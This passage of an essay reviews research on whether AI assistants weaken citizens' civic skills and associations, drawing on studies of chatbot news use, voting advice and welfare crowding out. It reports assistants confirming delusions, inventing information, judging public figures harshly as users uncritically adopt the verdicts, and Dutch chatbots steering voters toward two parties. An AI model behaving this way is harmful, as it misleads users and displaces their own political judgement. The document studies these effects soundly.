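The study that has had the most press attention provides less evidence about lost skills. Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, used scalp electrodes to record the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays in three sessions. A third used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine and a third used neither. The ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is linked. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them.

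Most of this evidence shows what people do while they have help. People naturally struggle to quote sentences they didn't write, and their brain activity presumably differs when ChatGPT does the writing. To show a loss of skill, the researchers needed to take ChatGPT away, which they did in a fourth session. The former ChatGPT users still had weaker brain connectivity in some frequency bands when they wrote alone. But only 18 people took part, and some of them were switching from writing alone to using ChatGPT.

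Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that a study of this design would need about 159 people. They also say it is unclear how the original researchers corrected for running up to a thousand statistical tests, some of which would come out significant by chance. The original paper reports the fourth session's quoting results in opposite directions in two places. Weaker connectivity may reflect a change of strategy or lower motivation instead of less thinking. The search engine users, who also had outside help, could quote their essays as well as participants who had no help. On the study's website, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, the researchers call their conclusions preliminary and warn that they may not apply to other tasks.

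Surveys have larger samples but more trouble separating cause from effect. In *AI Tools in Society* (2025), Michael Gerlich found that people who used AI more often tended to do worse on measures of critical thinking and to hand over more of their thinking. AI may have weakened their thinking. But people who already found hard thinking difficult or unpleasant may have turned to AI more readily, or something else, such as an exhausting job, may have caused both. The survey results would be the same in each case. If the second explanation is right, taking AI away wouldn't improve these people's thinking and would leave them with less help.

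Asking the same people again a year later would show which came first, though it still wouldn't rule out the exhausting job as an explanation. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) suggests, only as a possibility, that students fall into a "cognitive debt cycle", in which delegating weakens their skills and weaker skills lead them to delegate more. It also found that students further along in their degrees, and those with more experience of AI, were not using it any more responsibly, which counts against the reassurance that students will learn responsible use with time.

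### Pilots and pocket calculators

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots' ability to read the instruments and handle the controls was mostly intact, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of flying by hand, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and noticing that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

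The study didn't test the pilots before they had automation, but they must all have shown these abilities to qualify, so it is reasonable to call this a loss. The study also suggests that disuse affects some skills more than others. The pilots kept their hand-eye skills but got worse at working out what was going on, which is also most of what a citizen must do with a council budget.

Pocket calculators are the best counterexample. Many parents and teachers feared that children who used them would never learn arithmetic. Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart pooled 79 research reports in 1986 and found that average pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally got better at working with pencil and paper. The exception was fourth grade, at about age nine, when sustained use seemed to hold them back. Aimee Ellington's 2003 meta-analysis of 54 studies found that calculators did not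 hinder pupils' mathematical skills, even when pupils were tested without them.

Schools had kept teaching arithmetic, so calculators didn't replace the practice. Pupils also still had to decide which sum to do. A pupil using a calculator for a word problem about two trains has to work out what to divide by what, whereas a chatbot can solve the whole problem. AI in general is therefore less like a calculator than its defenders suggest, but an assistant that left the user to frame the question and judge the answer would be much more like one. The fourth-grade result suggests that even calculators can be introduced too early.

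### From fractions to public meetings

No participant in these experiments had to question a budget, chair a meeting or persuade a neighbour. How far the results apply to civic capacity depends on the skill. Following a planning notice mostly requires reading, which Liu and colleagues tested directly. Finding errors in an official's figures is somewhat like finding a fault in code. But bargaining and losing a vote gracefully involve other people, and the participants worked alone.

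Practice at one task usually does little for a very different one. Few people would expect learning fractions to make someone a better chair of a residents' association, so missing out on fractions shouldn't make anyone a worse one. The results therefore apply to civic life only if AI replaces civic practice itself or weakens something that many tasks require.

Persistence is the obvious candidate for a link between task skills and civic ones. Public business is slow and often dull, and most people can walk away from it at no immediate loss, much as participants could press the skip button. If an assistant made people readier to give up in general, committees and campaigns would suffer as well as homework. But Liu and colleagues tested people only on the kind of problem they had just had help with. An experiment could give people AI for one kind of work and then measure how long they kept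 trying to reach a compromise with strangers. If they gave up no sooner than people who had worked without AI, it would seem that AI help doesn't weaken civic skills by making people less persistent.

The colonoscopists also had a well-practised skill to lose. Many adults haven't been to a public meeting in years, and an assistant can't take away practice they weren't getting. It might even prompt some of them to write to the council for the first time. The people with most to lose are the few who already run things, and the young people who would otherwise have learned from them. Researchers would therefore need to know how much civic practice people had before AI, and how much of it AI replaced. (Whether people ask AI for political and moral judgements in the first place is a separate question.)

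The most useful study would measure both kinds of skill in the same people. Volunteers could work through a real local dispute with or without an AI assistant. A month later, they would work through a new dispute without AI, first alone with the documents and then in a group that had to reach a decision. If the people who understood the documents less well also contributed less to the group, the results on students and programmers would be a reasonable guide to how AI affects citizens. If the two skills were unrelated, further experiments on fractions would help little, and researchers would need to study meetings directly.

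## Do citizens hand their political judgement to AI?

Most people do not yet get their political views from AI. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (Reuters Institute, 2026), an international survey, found that 10% of people use a chatbot for news each week, up from 7% in 2025, but only 1% call it their main source. Most of the growth came from parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America and southern and eastern Europe. Press Gazette notes that chatbot use for news is not rising in the UK or the US.

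Young people use chatbots for news more than old people do (17% of the youngest group, 5% of the oldest). People who say they are extremely interested in news also use chatbots for it more than those who say they are not very interested (19%, compared with 7%). So far AI seems to attract people who pay attention to public affairs rather than the withdrawn citizens Tocqueville had in mind.

Surveys about elections give similar figures. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,499 eligible voters in the days after the UK general election of July 2024. About 13% had asked a chatbot about current affairs or politics in the previous four weeks. The paper describes this as information relevant to their electoral choice, but the question covered any political issue, so some may not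 have been thinking about their vote. Asked separately where they had found out about politics, 9% named chatbots and 54% named television.

Before the October 2025 election in the Netherlands, a group of universities asked 1,220 people whether they would ask AI for advice on candidates, parties or election issues. AlgoSoc's *1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI* (2025) reports that 10% said they were likely to and 77% said they were not. Among people under 35, 17.2% said they were likely to, compared with 5.9% of those aged 55 and over. The survey measured intentions, which people may have been embarrassed to admit. It did not count the people who asked an assistant how to vote and then followed its suggestion.

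### What people ask for

*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) analysed 4.3 million real conversations with AI from three public collections, dating from 2023 to 2025. Based on AI models' classification of the users' messages, 3.9% of conversations had some political content. Zu defined politics broadly enough to include questions about benefit forms as well as presidents.

| What users wanted | Share of about 249,000 political messages |
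|---|---|
| Information or an explanation | 64.7% |
| Help with writing | 13.0% |
| A document summarised, translated or otherwise processed | 11.8% |
| To state or argue an opinion | 9.4% |
| Help with mobilising, party work, or a public agency or legal problem | Just over 1% |

Only 4.8% of political conversations in the largest collection were about elections and voting, while 18.7% were about government services. Users were typically trying to understand something or get something done.

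The people in these collections had agreed to share their conversations or had published them, so they don't represent all users. The classification was also rather generous, as people who checked a sample disagreed with about a quarter of the main model's "political" labels. More importantly for the Tocquevillian argument, Zu had no separate category for users who ask an assistant what they should think. "What would this law do?" and "Is this law a good idea?" could both count as requests for information, though only the second is a request for a judgement.

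In the Reuters Institute's survey, 42% of people who use chatbots for news ask follow-up questions, and 33% ask whether a news source is reliable. Deciding whom to believe is part of political judgement, so the second group has handed over some of it, though they have at least noticed that a source might be unreliable. Across 27 countries, only 9% of respondents use chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents, a little under half of those users, said they often or always click through from a chatbot to the original story. They were also more likely than search engine users to say that they clicked to check the news. These answers don't suggest blind trust, although people tend to overstate how careful they are in surveys like this.

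### A million and a half conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied directly whether people hand over their judgement, using 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically theirs, or their actions don't fit their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest.

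| What goes wrong | In the forest example | What counted as severe |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | An assistant leads the person to think the forest is only scrubland | The assistant confirms a delusion or makes up information |
| Distorted value judgements | The person feels pressed into putting economic needs before the forest | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the assistant |
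| Distorted actions | The person asks AI to draft a public comment, and it misstates their position | The user leaves many decisions, in many parts of life, to the assistant |

Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values or what they did afterwards. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly had another AI model rate the potential for each kind of distortion, from none to severe. The potential for distorted beliefs was severe in 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300. Severe potential for each of the other two kinds was rarer, but still appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations.

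Milder cases were much more common in some subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion. The figure was about 5% for health and for society and culture, the subject closest to politics, and below 1% for software. In a moderate case, for example, a user regularly treats the assistant as the judge of right and wrong. Most of the verdicts people asked for were about partners, relatives and themselves, but one group of conversations included public figures and institutions. In that group, the assistant judged character firmly, with words such as "pathetic" and "monsters", and did not help users work out their own values. The users accepted its verdicts without question.

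Users also seem to have liked these conversations. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, the ones with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings were well below average when there were signs, often expressions of regret, that users had acted against their own values or adopted a value judgement that wasn't theirs. But ratings were above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, which makes sense because people who have been misled usually don't know it. The ratings cover whole conversations, so users may have liked something else about them. Still, a company that trained its assistant to win approval could not count on users to object when the assistant took over their judgement.

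The low rate of severe cases is good evidence that people seldom surrender their judgement in an obvious way, but it is much weaker evidence about soft despotism. Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by what happens to a person's beliefs, judgements and actions, rather than by what the person can still do. Suppose someone asks Claude about every local issue, gets accurate answers that suit their values, and votes accordingly for twenty years. No single conversation would look disempowering, even if by the end they could not form a view on a bus lane without help. The researchers examined each conversation separately, so they could not have seen such a habit develop.

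The measure can also overstate how often assistants disempower people. The paper compares an assistant to a doctor, who could disempower patients because they depend on the doctor's knowledge, but who usually helps them. In some of the 5% of conversations about society and culture, the assistant may likewise have helped users rather than disempowered them.

### Does asking AI leave people worse informed?

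If chatbots misinformed people, relying on them would be a mistake even for someone who kept all their civic skills. Luettgau and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether chatbots misinform people in a trial with 1,147 people in the UK. This appears to be the experiment that Page cites. Participants rated how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. They then researched two of the four subjects with either a chatbot or an ordinary search engine and rated the statements again.

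Both groups' ratings became slightly more accurate, by nearly the same amount. Research also moved political opinions slightly in a progressive direction, by about the same amount in both groups. The chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for the other group. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* concludes that worries about chatbots and elections may be "somewhat exaggerated".

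The trial rules out a large disadvantage for chatbots compared with search engines, but either could still be modestly better. Luettgau and colleagues estimated the difference between them at 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13, compared with 0.26 for the effect of doing any research at all. They had decided beforehand to treat any difference within 0.05 of zero as negligible. The interval extends beyond that range, so the trial does not quite prove that the two are equally good.

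Experiments in the United States support the same conclusion. Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* asked people about crime rates and vaccine safety. Those who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no help and about as much as people who used Google. Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some California voters BallotBot, a chatbot that could consult the official guide to the November 2024 ballot measures, and gave others an ordinary digital voter guide. The BallotBot users answered in-depth questions better and were less overconfident. Less-informed voters also found that getting information took less effort with BallotBot. This last result matters for the Tocquevillian argument because effort is one of the things that keeps people away from public business.

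Chatbots can also change political opinions, according to a study of nearly 77,000 UK participants described in the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025). But when Luettgau and colleagues instructed a chatbot to persuade or flatter people who were researching an issue, those people's beliefs changed no more than the beliefs of people who used an ordinary chatbot.

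All of this is evidence against the fear that AI will leave citizens ignorant, but it is weaker evidence about their judgement, because the researchers in the UK trial chose the topics and told people to look into them. Citizens at home have to notice for themselves that a topic matters, and decide when to stop asking questions and make up their minds.

### Chatbots as voting advisers

Citizens who ask a chatbot which party to vote for hand over more of their political judgement than those who ask it about crime rates. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues warned in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) that even weak biases in chatbots could shift the beliefs of a large population of users. They also reported that in everyday use the main chatbots gave carefully balanced answers and often refused to take sides.

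Chatbots gave answers that were far from balanced when the Dutch data protection authority asked them to pick parties before the general election of 29 October 2025. Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) reports that the authority invented 1,500 voters with various policy preferences and asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Mistral and Grok for the three parties that suited each voter best. It compared the answers with those of Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two established websites that match voters' views to party positions.

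According to *AP warns* (2025), a press release from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the green-left alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases. For one chatbot, the figure was over 80%. Voters with right-wing views tended to get the PVV, and voters with left-wing views tended to get GroenLinks-PvdA. Some parties, including the Christian Democrats (CDA), almost never came first, even for an invented voter who agreed with them on everything.

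This was bad advice, but the voters were imaginary, so the test can't show whether real ones would have taken it. The election result gives a rough indication. In *Veelstemmig*, a report on the Dutch national election study, Huijsmans, Harteveld and colleagues record that the liberal party D66 won the most votes, although the chatbots had seldom put it first. D66 and the PVV won the same number of seats. Chatbots evidently did not decide this election. They could still matter in a closer one, or if more people used them, since 40% of Dutch voters chose their party in the last few days or on the day itself.

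The problem came back in the municipal elections of March 2026, this time with websites that used AI to give voting advice. In written answers published that month by the lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2026), interior minister Heerma shared MPs' concern about inaccurate advice. One website had reportedly recommended parties that weren't standing. Heerma did not know how many people had used such sites, and advised voters to follow debates, read party programmes and talk to other people as well.

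Better design can fix some of this. Euronews (2025) describes Wahl.Chat, a voting chatbot that answers from party manifestos and tells users when a party has not addressed their question. Users of a similar prototype, in *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), mostly felt that they understood the political landscape better afterwards. But even if a chatbot's advice were perfectly accurate, voters who followed it might not be making their own choice. The same concern applies less strongly to Kieskompas and StemWijzer, which also do the matching for voters but require them to take a position on the issues first and let anyone check how the result was reached.

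### Letters to the authorities

People also let AI write to officials for them. In Zu's data, people asked for help with writing in 13.0% of political messages, or about 32,000. This is an upper limit on requests for letters to authorities, because it includes all kinds of political text. Some of the drafts were probably never sent. Counting the AI-written letters that officials receive would require checking the letters themselves, which is difficult if people have edited them.

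For many letters, it hardly matters who wrote the words. A person who has received the wrong tax bill already knows what they want, and an AI assistant saves them the tedious work of writing the letter. The same is true of someone who uses AI to translate a reply from the tax office.

It matters more when the writer doesn't yet have a settled view. Suppose the council plans to cut a bus route, and a resident asks an assistant to object. A minute later she has a good letter about elderly passengers, air quality and trade on the high street. If she had written it herself, she would have had to decide which of these she cared about, and might have realised that she mainly needed the bus for hospital appointments. At the public meeting, a councillor offers to keep one bus every two hours. If she has worked out her own reasons, she can say at once whether that would do. If she hasn't, she will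 have to ask the assistant again. (Kosmyna and colleagues' ChatGPT users, who had trouble quoting from their own essays, might recognise her position.)

Sharma and colleagues would count the letter as a distorted action if it misrepresented her. An assistant that knew her well could avoid this by writing a letter she agreed with completely, but she would still have skipped working out what she thought.

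But many people would never have written the letter without AI. Zu suggests that assistants handle requests that might otherwise have gone to websites, human helpers or "nowhere at all". *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) summarises Sharoff's argument that public debate favours people who already know the right vocabulary and style. Others have relevant experience but struggle to put it in a form that officials recognise. AI can explain the council's language to them and turn their experience into an argument, although Sharoff warns that it may introduce errors or bias.

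When a resident tells the assistant, "I need this bus to get to dialysis, and a taxi costs a day's pay," she supplies the reason herself, and the assistant only puts it into a letter that the council will take seriously. This makes someone who could not write such a letter before more capable as a citizen. The help does not seem like a step towards despotism just because a retired lawyer could have managed without it.

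Jackson and Woolley (2025), in *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy*, warn that efforts to replace political communication with AI may erode representative democracy. That danger seems greatest if the assistant supplies the opinion as well as the prose. To find out how often this happens, researchers could interview people a week after they sent a letter of objection, without letting them reread it. They could ask for the main reason for the objection and what compromise the person would accept. If people who had AI help answered no worse than people who wrote alone, the help would have done little to weaken their political judgement.

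### Relying on a source and giving up judgement

Voters have always relied on parties, friends and newspapers to help them judge political questions, and some would like to hand over more. Nearly half of the Dutch voters in Huijsmans and colleagues' study supported letting experts take over decisions, a wish that has little to do with chatbots. Relying on someone else's judgement does not by itself make a people unfit for self-government, since citizens of every self-governing country have done it.

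A reader can trust a newspaper without giving up their judgement. They know roughly which way it leans, and they would stop trusting it if it kept getting things wrong. Other people read the same editorial, so rival papers and readers can point out its mistakes. A chatbot gives its advice in private. Each voter in the Dutch test would have seen one plausible recommendation, and the bias became visible only because the authority could compare 1,500 of them. People who rely on chatbots therefore need someone to run such tests and publish the results.

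But people can give up their judgement even to a source that is always right, so accuracy is not enough. It matters more whether they still have reasons of their own that could lead them to disagree with it. Suppose two voters use an assistant and choose the same party. One has decided that rents matter most to her, asks what each party would do about them, and checks the answer against two manifestos. The other describes himself in a few lines and asks which party to vote for.

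Most of the requests in Zu's data look more like hers than his, although the records can't show what people did with the answers. Nobody could tell the two voters apart on election day. If rents are still rising two years later, she will know that the party has let her down and can tell her representative. He has no particular promise to hold the party to, so he will have to ask the assistant whether it has let him down.

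## Does outside help weaken civic associations?

A voter who knows that her party has broken its promise on rents can do little about it alone. She would do better in a tenants' association, where others share her complaint and someone knows how to reach the councillor. Tocqueville thought that running an association also teaches people to govern themselves, and that people stop bothering with associations when a larger power does the work for them. Economists call it crowding out when outside help reduces voluntary or shared effort.

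The case against AI assistants depends on both claims. Citizens lose less when associations close if those associations teach them nothing, and AI assistants probably won't close associations if other outside help doesn't. Researchers were testing both claims long before AI assistants were available.

### Do associations train citizens or attract them?

People who belong to associations are more active in politics than people who don't. This could be because associations train their members to take part, or because the sort of person who joins a choir also tends to join a political party.

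Van der Meer and van Ingen's *Schools of democracy* (2009) uses a survey of 28,439 adults in 17 European countries (counting East and West Germany separately) to try to tell these explanations apart. In 2002 and 2003, respondents reported whether they belonged to various kinds of group, took part in the activities, volunteered or gave money, and whether they had done anything political, such as contacting a politician or signing a petition. If associations train people, members who turn up and help to run things should be much more politically active than members who only pay a subscription. Choirs and sports clubs should also train people at least as well as campaigning groups do, because the political scientist Robert Putnam and others have praised them for bringing different people together as equals.

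In every country, people involved in groups were more politically active, even after the researchers allowed for education, income, age and much else. But the rest of the pattern did not look much like training. The link was weakest for leisure groups and strongest for activist ones, and people who had only joined or donated were already much more active than people with no involvement at all. For some of the results, the table shows how much higher the odds were that people involved in a kind of group had contacted a politician, worked for a party, worn a campaign badge or given money to a political organisation, compared with people who had nothing to do with that kind of group.

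| Kind of group | People involved in one way, usually by joining or donating | People involved in all four ways |
|---|---|---|
| Leisure (sports, cultural and social clubs) | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |
| Interest (unions, professional and consumer bodies) | 1.4 times | 3.0 times |
| Activist (environmental, humanitarian and peace groups) | 1.6 times | 3.4 times |

Van der Meer and van Ingen conclude that associations are "pools of democracy", which gather people who are already politically active, rather than schools that teach people to be active. Someone who only posts an annual cheque to an environmental charity gets no practice at chairing a meeting, so such practice can't explain why that person is politically active.

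Van der Meer and van Ingen go a little too far in calling the extra effect of active involvement marginal. That is fair for leisure groups, where even people involved in three ways had odds only 1.6 times as high. But in interest and activist groups, the most involved people had about twice the odds of people who had only joined or donated. This difference doesn't show whether the groups trained these people or merely attracted people who were already keen, and van der Meer and van Ingen accept that a survey taken at one time can't settle which came first.

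The study also found that civic skills did not explain the link between groups and politics. But the survey measured skills only by asking people whether they found politics too complicated and whether they thought they could take an active role in a political group. Their answers might not change after they learned a skill such as calming an angry meeting.

Civic capacity includes ties between people as well as skills, so an association is worth having even if it only brings together people who are willing to act. Suppose a tenants' association teaches its members no skills but helps the twenty people on the estate who are willing to argue with a landlord find one another. If it closed, each of them would be as skilled as before, but they would find it much harder to act together.

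### What jury service does to jurors

Courts summon jurors instead of waiting for volunteers, so juries provide a better test of whether taking part changes people. Gastil, Deess and colleagues (2008), in *Jury Service and Electoral Participation*, collected court records on 13,237 jurors in eight American counties and matched them, where they could, with official records of which elections each person had voted in. For comparison, they used jurors whose trials ended early, for instance because of a settlement or mistrial. These jurors had also answered the summons and sat in the jury box, but they never got to deliberate and decide the case.

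Turnout rose only among jurors who had previously voted in fewer than half of elections and then sat on a criminal jury. Compared with similar people whose trials had stopped early, their turnout was about 4 percentage points higher if the jury reached a full verdict and about 7 points higher if it deadlocked on at least one charge. Each extra charge against the defendant added about one more point. Alternates, who hear the evidence but don't join the deliberation, showed no significant change. The typical juror's voting record covered about five years before the trial and five years after it, so the increase was not short-lived.

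Gastil and colleagues also interviewed 12 jurors, nine of whom mentioned voting unprompted when discussing what jury service meant or which duties it resembled. In a separate survey in one county, whether jurors deliberated and how they felt about their service both helped predict how often they voted afterwards.

This is decent evidence of a small effect on some people. The 4-point rise was significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than usual, which the researchers defended partly because they were repeating an earlier study. They found no effect on regular voters or on civil jurors as a whole, even though Tocqueville valued civil juries most. Civil jurors do seem to vote more afterwards if their jury had twelve members or had to be unanimous. The analysis also left out people who had never voted, and about a third of the jurors didn't appear in the voter files. We therefore learn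 little about the people furthest from public life, whom a school of citizenship would most need to reach.

Deadlocked juries deliberated for nine hours on average, compared with three and a half for juries that reached full verdicts, and Gastil and colleagues suggest that the longer argument made a stronger impression on jurors. The data can't confirm this, because the gap between 4 and 7 points is well within the margin of error. But if the explanation is right, jurors gained most from the least efficient juries, and a helper that brought them to agreement quickly might have removed much of the benefit.

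The jury results and the European survey together suggest that people learn citizenship more from having to decide something with strangers than from belonging to a group. If so, AI assistants would do more harm by replacing committee meetings than by reducing membership in bowling clubs.

### Tocqueville on poor relief

Tocqueville argued in *Mémoire sur le paupérisme* that outside help weakens ties between people. He presented the paper to the academy of Cherbourg in 1835, two years after a journey to England. He had noticed that England, the most prosperous country in Europe, also had a huge number of paupers. A sixth of the English lived on public charity, compared with perhaps one person in 25 in much poorer Portugal. English law gave the poor a right to relief, and each parish taxed its residents to pay for it.

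Much of Tocqueville's *Memoir on Pauperism* argues that a legal right to relief makes people idle, but it also argues that this right damages the relationship between those who pay and those who receive. When a rich man gives alms, he takes an interest in the fate of the person he is helping, who feels grateful in return. This forms a "moral tie", in the English translation that Patheos reprints, between two classes that otherwise have every reason to keep apart. Tocqueville argues that legal relief breaks this tie. The taxpayer, whom nobody consulted, sees the pauper as a "greedy stranger", and the pauper feels no gratitude for a benefit that nobody could refuse him. Tocqueville adds that private charity is almost unknown in countries that organise public charity.

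Tocqueville's best example comes from a hearing before English magistrates. A pregnant woman asked for relief because her husband had gone to sea and sent nothing home. Her father-in-law, a well-off merchant in the same town, refused to support her. The magistrates tried to shame him into it, failed, and ordered the parish to pay. The landowner Tocqueville was staying with told him that the merchant would certainly have helped if the poor law had not existed. The landowner may have been right, but he was guessing, and if he was wrong, the woman would have had nothing without the poor law.

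The tie between rich and poor that Tocqueville mourned is also an odd one for a supporter of self-government to defend, because the rich man gives only if he chooses to and the poor man has to stay on good terms with him. Pettit would call this domination, and a legal right to relief is one way to escape it. Almsgiving also gives neither man practice at running things with other people. Poor relief could therefore eliminate private alms without doing much damage to civic capacity.

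Tocqueville knew that private charity was not enough. He accepted permanent public help for children, the old, the sick and the insane, temporary help after disasters, and free schools for the poor. He promised a sequel on how to prevent poverty but never finished it. According to The Philanthropic Enterprise's *Poverty and Politics in Tocqueville’s Memoir on Pauperism*, his notebooks show he considered, among other things, associations to end begging and savings banks funded by both donors and the poor. So he was looking for a way to relieve poverty that would also give people something to run together.

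### When government took over the churches' charity

The United States in the 1930s offers better evidence. In 1926 American congregations spent more than $150 million on things other than their own upkeep, while state and local governments spent about $60 million on charity. Under the New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's programme of relief and public works during the Depression, public aid grew more than sixfold between 1933 and 1939, and church charity shrank.

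The Depression itself could explain both changes, since people who have lost their jobs give less to their churches and need more relief. *Faith-Based Charity and Crowd Out During the Great Depression* (Gruber and Hungerman, 2005) addresses this problem by using differences in seniority on the House Appropriations Committee. States tended to get more New Deal money if their representative had served longer on the committee, and length of service had no obvious connection to how generous their churches were. Gruber and Hungerman could therefore estimate how relief affected charitable spending in six large Protestant denominations. A second method, based on legal restrictions on how states could finance relief, gave a somewhat larger effect.

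Each extra dollar of New Deal relief reduced church charity by about three cents. Church charity had initially been only about a tenth of the New Deal's eventual size, so this amounted to a fall of 30%, which accounts for virtually all of the decline in church charity between 1933 and 1939. Most earlier studies of charitable giving had found that government spending displaced few donations, or even increased them. Gruber and Hungerman suspect that some of these studies missed the effect because charities that are good at raising money attract both donations and government grants.

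Crowding out can be real and large, but Gruber and Hungerman measured money, and their figures include foreign missions and other spending as well as local relief. A federal census counted more church members nationally in 1936 than in 1926, even though fewer churches responded. People had reasons to go to church that government relief did not replace. When the New Deal took over one of the churches' tasks, church members lost whatever practice they had been getting at that task, but they still had a congregation to run.

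Churches can also take such work back. Gruber and Hungerman cite an earlier study of one denomination after the government cut welfare for immigrants in the 1990s. For each dollar the government cut, the churches spent 20 to 38 cents more. This suggests that people can recover a lost habit, although it was easier here because the churches still existed.

In another study, Hungerman looked at United Methodist churches after the government expanded a benefit in 1991 for poor people who are old or disabled. The churches' charitable spending fell, but almost entirely in communities where most people were of the same race. Racially mixed communities had shown less altruism before the change. Outside help can only displace effort that people are already making, so it may displace little in neighbourhoods where nobody has held a residents' meeting for years.

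### Generous states with busy clubs

European survey data suggest that outside help does not empty associations. In *The social capital of European welfare states*, van Oorschot and Arts (2005) used a survey of nearly 29,000 people from 1999 and 2000 to compare 23 countries on eight kinds of "social capital", the networks, trust and norms that help people cooperate. Countries that spent more on welfare tended to have more members of associations, more active members and more trust, and their people valued friends more and spent more time with them. In Sweden, which has a large welfare state, people took an active part in one association each on average, compared with 0.2 in Portugal.

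National wealth explains some of this. When van Oorschot and Arts compared whole countries and controlled for national income, the link between welfare spending and membership was no longer statistically significant. When they compared individuals, and controlled for personal circumstances as well as their country's income, inequality and religion, people in higher-spending countries still belonged to more associations. This evidence is weaker than the sample of 29,000 people suggests, because it compares only 23 welfare states, but the result is the opposite of what crowding out would predict.

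Honesty was the one clear exception, as people in higher-spending countries were somewhat more willing to excuse benefit fraud, tax evasion, lying and bribery. The results for political engagement and trust in other people were mixed.

Other research gives the thesis little more support. Visser, Gesthuizen and Scheepers, in *The crowding in hypothesis revisited*, found that when a government spent more on social protection, its people were more likely to have social contact and someone to confide in. *The welfare state and social capital in Europe* separates a welfare state's generosity from its size. More generous welfare states had more social capital and larger ones had less, but the relationship with generosity was much stronger. Kenworthy, in *Civic engagement*, sees no noteworthy connection between the size of government and civic engagement across rich countries.

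American history also counts against the thesis, though Tocqueville's readers often imagine that American associations flourished because the government stayed away. *A Nation of Organizers* (Skocpol, Ganz and Munson, 2000) reports that when local groups were most numerous, most of them belonged to regional or national federations with elected leaders, which copied the structure of American government. It therefore rejects the view that the classic groups were tiny, local and cut off from government. *Unsolved Mysteries* (The American Prospect, 2001) adds that federal and state governments often subsidised voluntary and religious groups and worked in partnership with them. The American Legion, a veterans' association, campaigned for the GI Bill of 1944, under which the government paid for millions of veterans to study. Winning these benefits did the Legion no harm, and gave it a new reason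 to exist because its members then needed to claim them.

These cases are a problem for the Tocquevillian argument, which assumes that more help means less cooperation. A Swede who doesn't have to worry about hospital bills has more time and money for a club. A state can also deliver its help through associations, which gives people what Olson called a selective incentive to join. Van Oorschot and Arts left unions out of one of their counts because, they say, Swedes and Danes had to belong to one to qualify for most social-security benefits.

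### What a defender can answer

Figures for active membership count against the claim that Nordic associations are hollow, with long lists of members who only pay. A defender of the thesis could more plausibly argue that countries where people were already good at organising used that ability to win generous welfare states, and that their associations still depend on those older habits. Van Oorschot and Arts admit that their data can't rule this out. But they also cite research on Sweden by the political scientist Bo Rothstein, who found that activity in voluntary organisations increased while the welfare state was growing, which suggests that any decline in those habits was slow.

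A better answer is that help crowds out only groups that do the same job. *Crowding out and in* (Norton, 2011) describes a study by Isabelle Stadelmann-Steffen that found less volunteering for welfare, health and anti-poverty causes in countries with more public welfare spending. A state pension doesn't replace a football club, so the club keeps its members. On this view, the welfare state did limited damage because it did only certain jobs, whereas an AI assistant will write the club's newsletter, explain its insurance and advise its members about their pensions.

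The defender can also point out that people may keep their friends but stop relying on them. Reeskens and van Oorschot (2014, *European feelings of deprivation amidst the financial crisis*) found that people in generous welfare states draw less on their networks for resources because fewer people there are in need. Most people would call this an improvement. It becomes a civic problem only if people used to learn that their neighbours had the same trouble by asking for help, as the two households with the same rent increase might have.

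But the strongest reply is that people have to act together to get and keep a welfare state, while anyone who wants more help from an AI assistant can buy a better subscription. Danes who want longer parental leave, for example, have to persuade other Danes through unions, parties and elections, and they have to keep persuading them or a later government may take it away.

### Television and broadband

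People also bring television and the internet into their homes without persuading anyone. In *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?* (2009), the economist Benjamin Olken studied villages on Java, Indonesia, where hills and mountains block broadcasts to some places but not others. People in villages with better reception watched more television and listened to more radio. They took part in fewer social activities and said they trusted other people less. Participation fell especially sharply in local government activities and in informal savings groups, whose members pool their money.

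This looks like the individualism Tocqueville described, brought by television, but the villages were no worse governed, at least by Olken's measures. Better reception had no apparent effect on discussion at village meetings or on corruption in a local road project. Perhaps a few active villagers are enough to monitor a road project. Or perhaps people who learned to govern before television came can keep a village well run for some time, and the damage would appear only after they retired.

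In *Broadband Internet and Social Capital* (2022), Geraci, Nardotto and colleagues found a similar decline in Britain. Home broadband ran over the old telephone network and slowed quickly as the line to the local equipment got longer, so households in otherwise similar places could get very different speeds. The researchers combined these differences with surveys that followed people between 1997 and 2017, and concluded that fast internet access had caused a significant decline in civic and political engagement.

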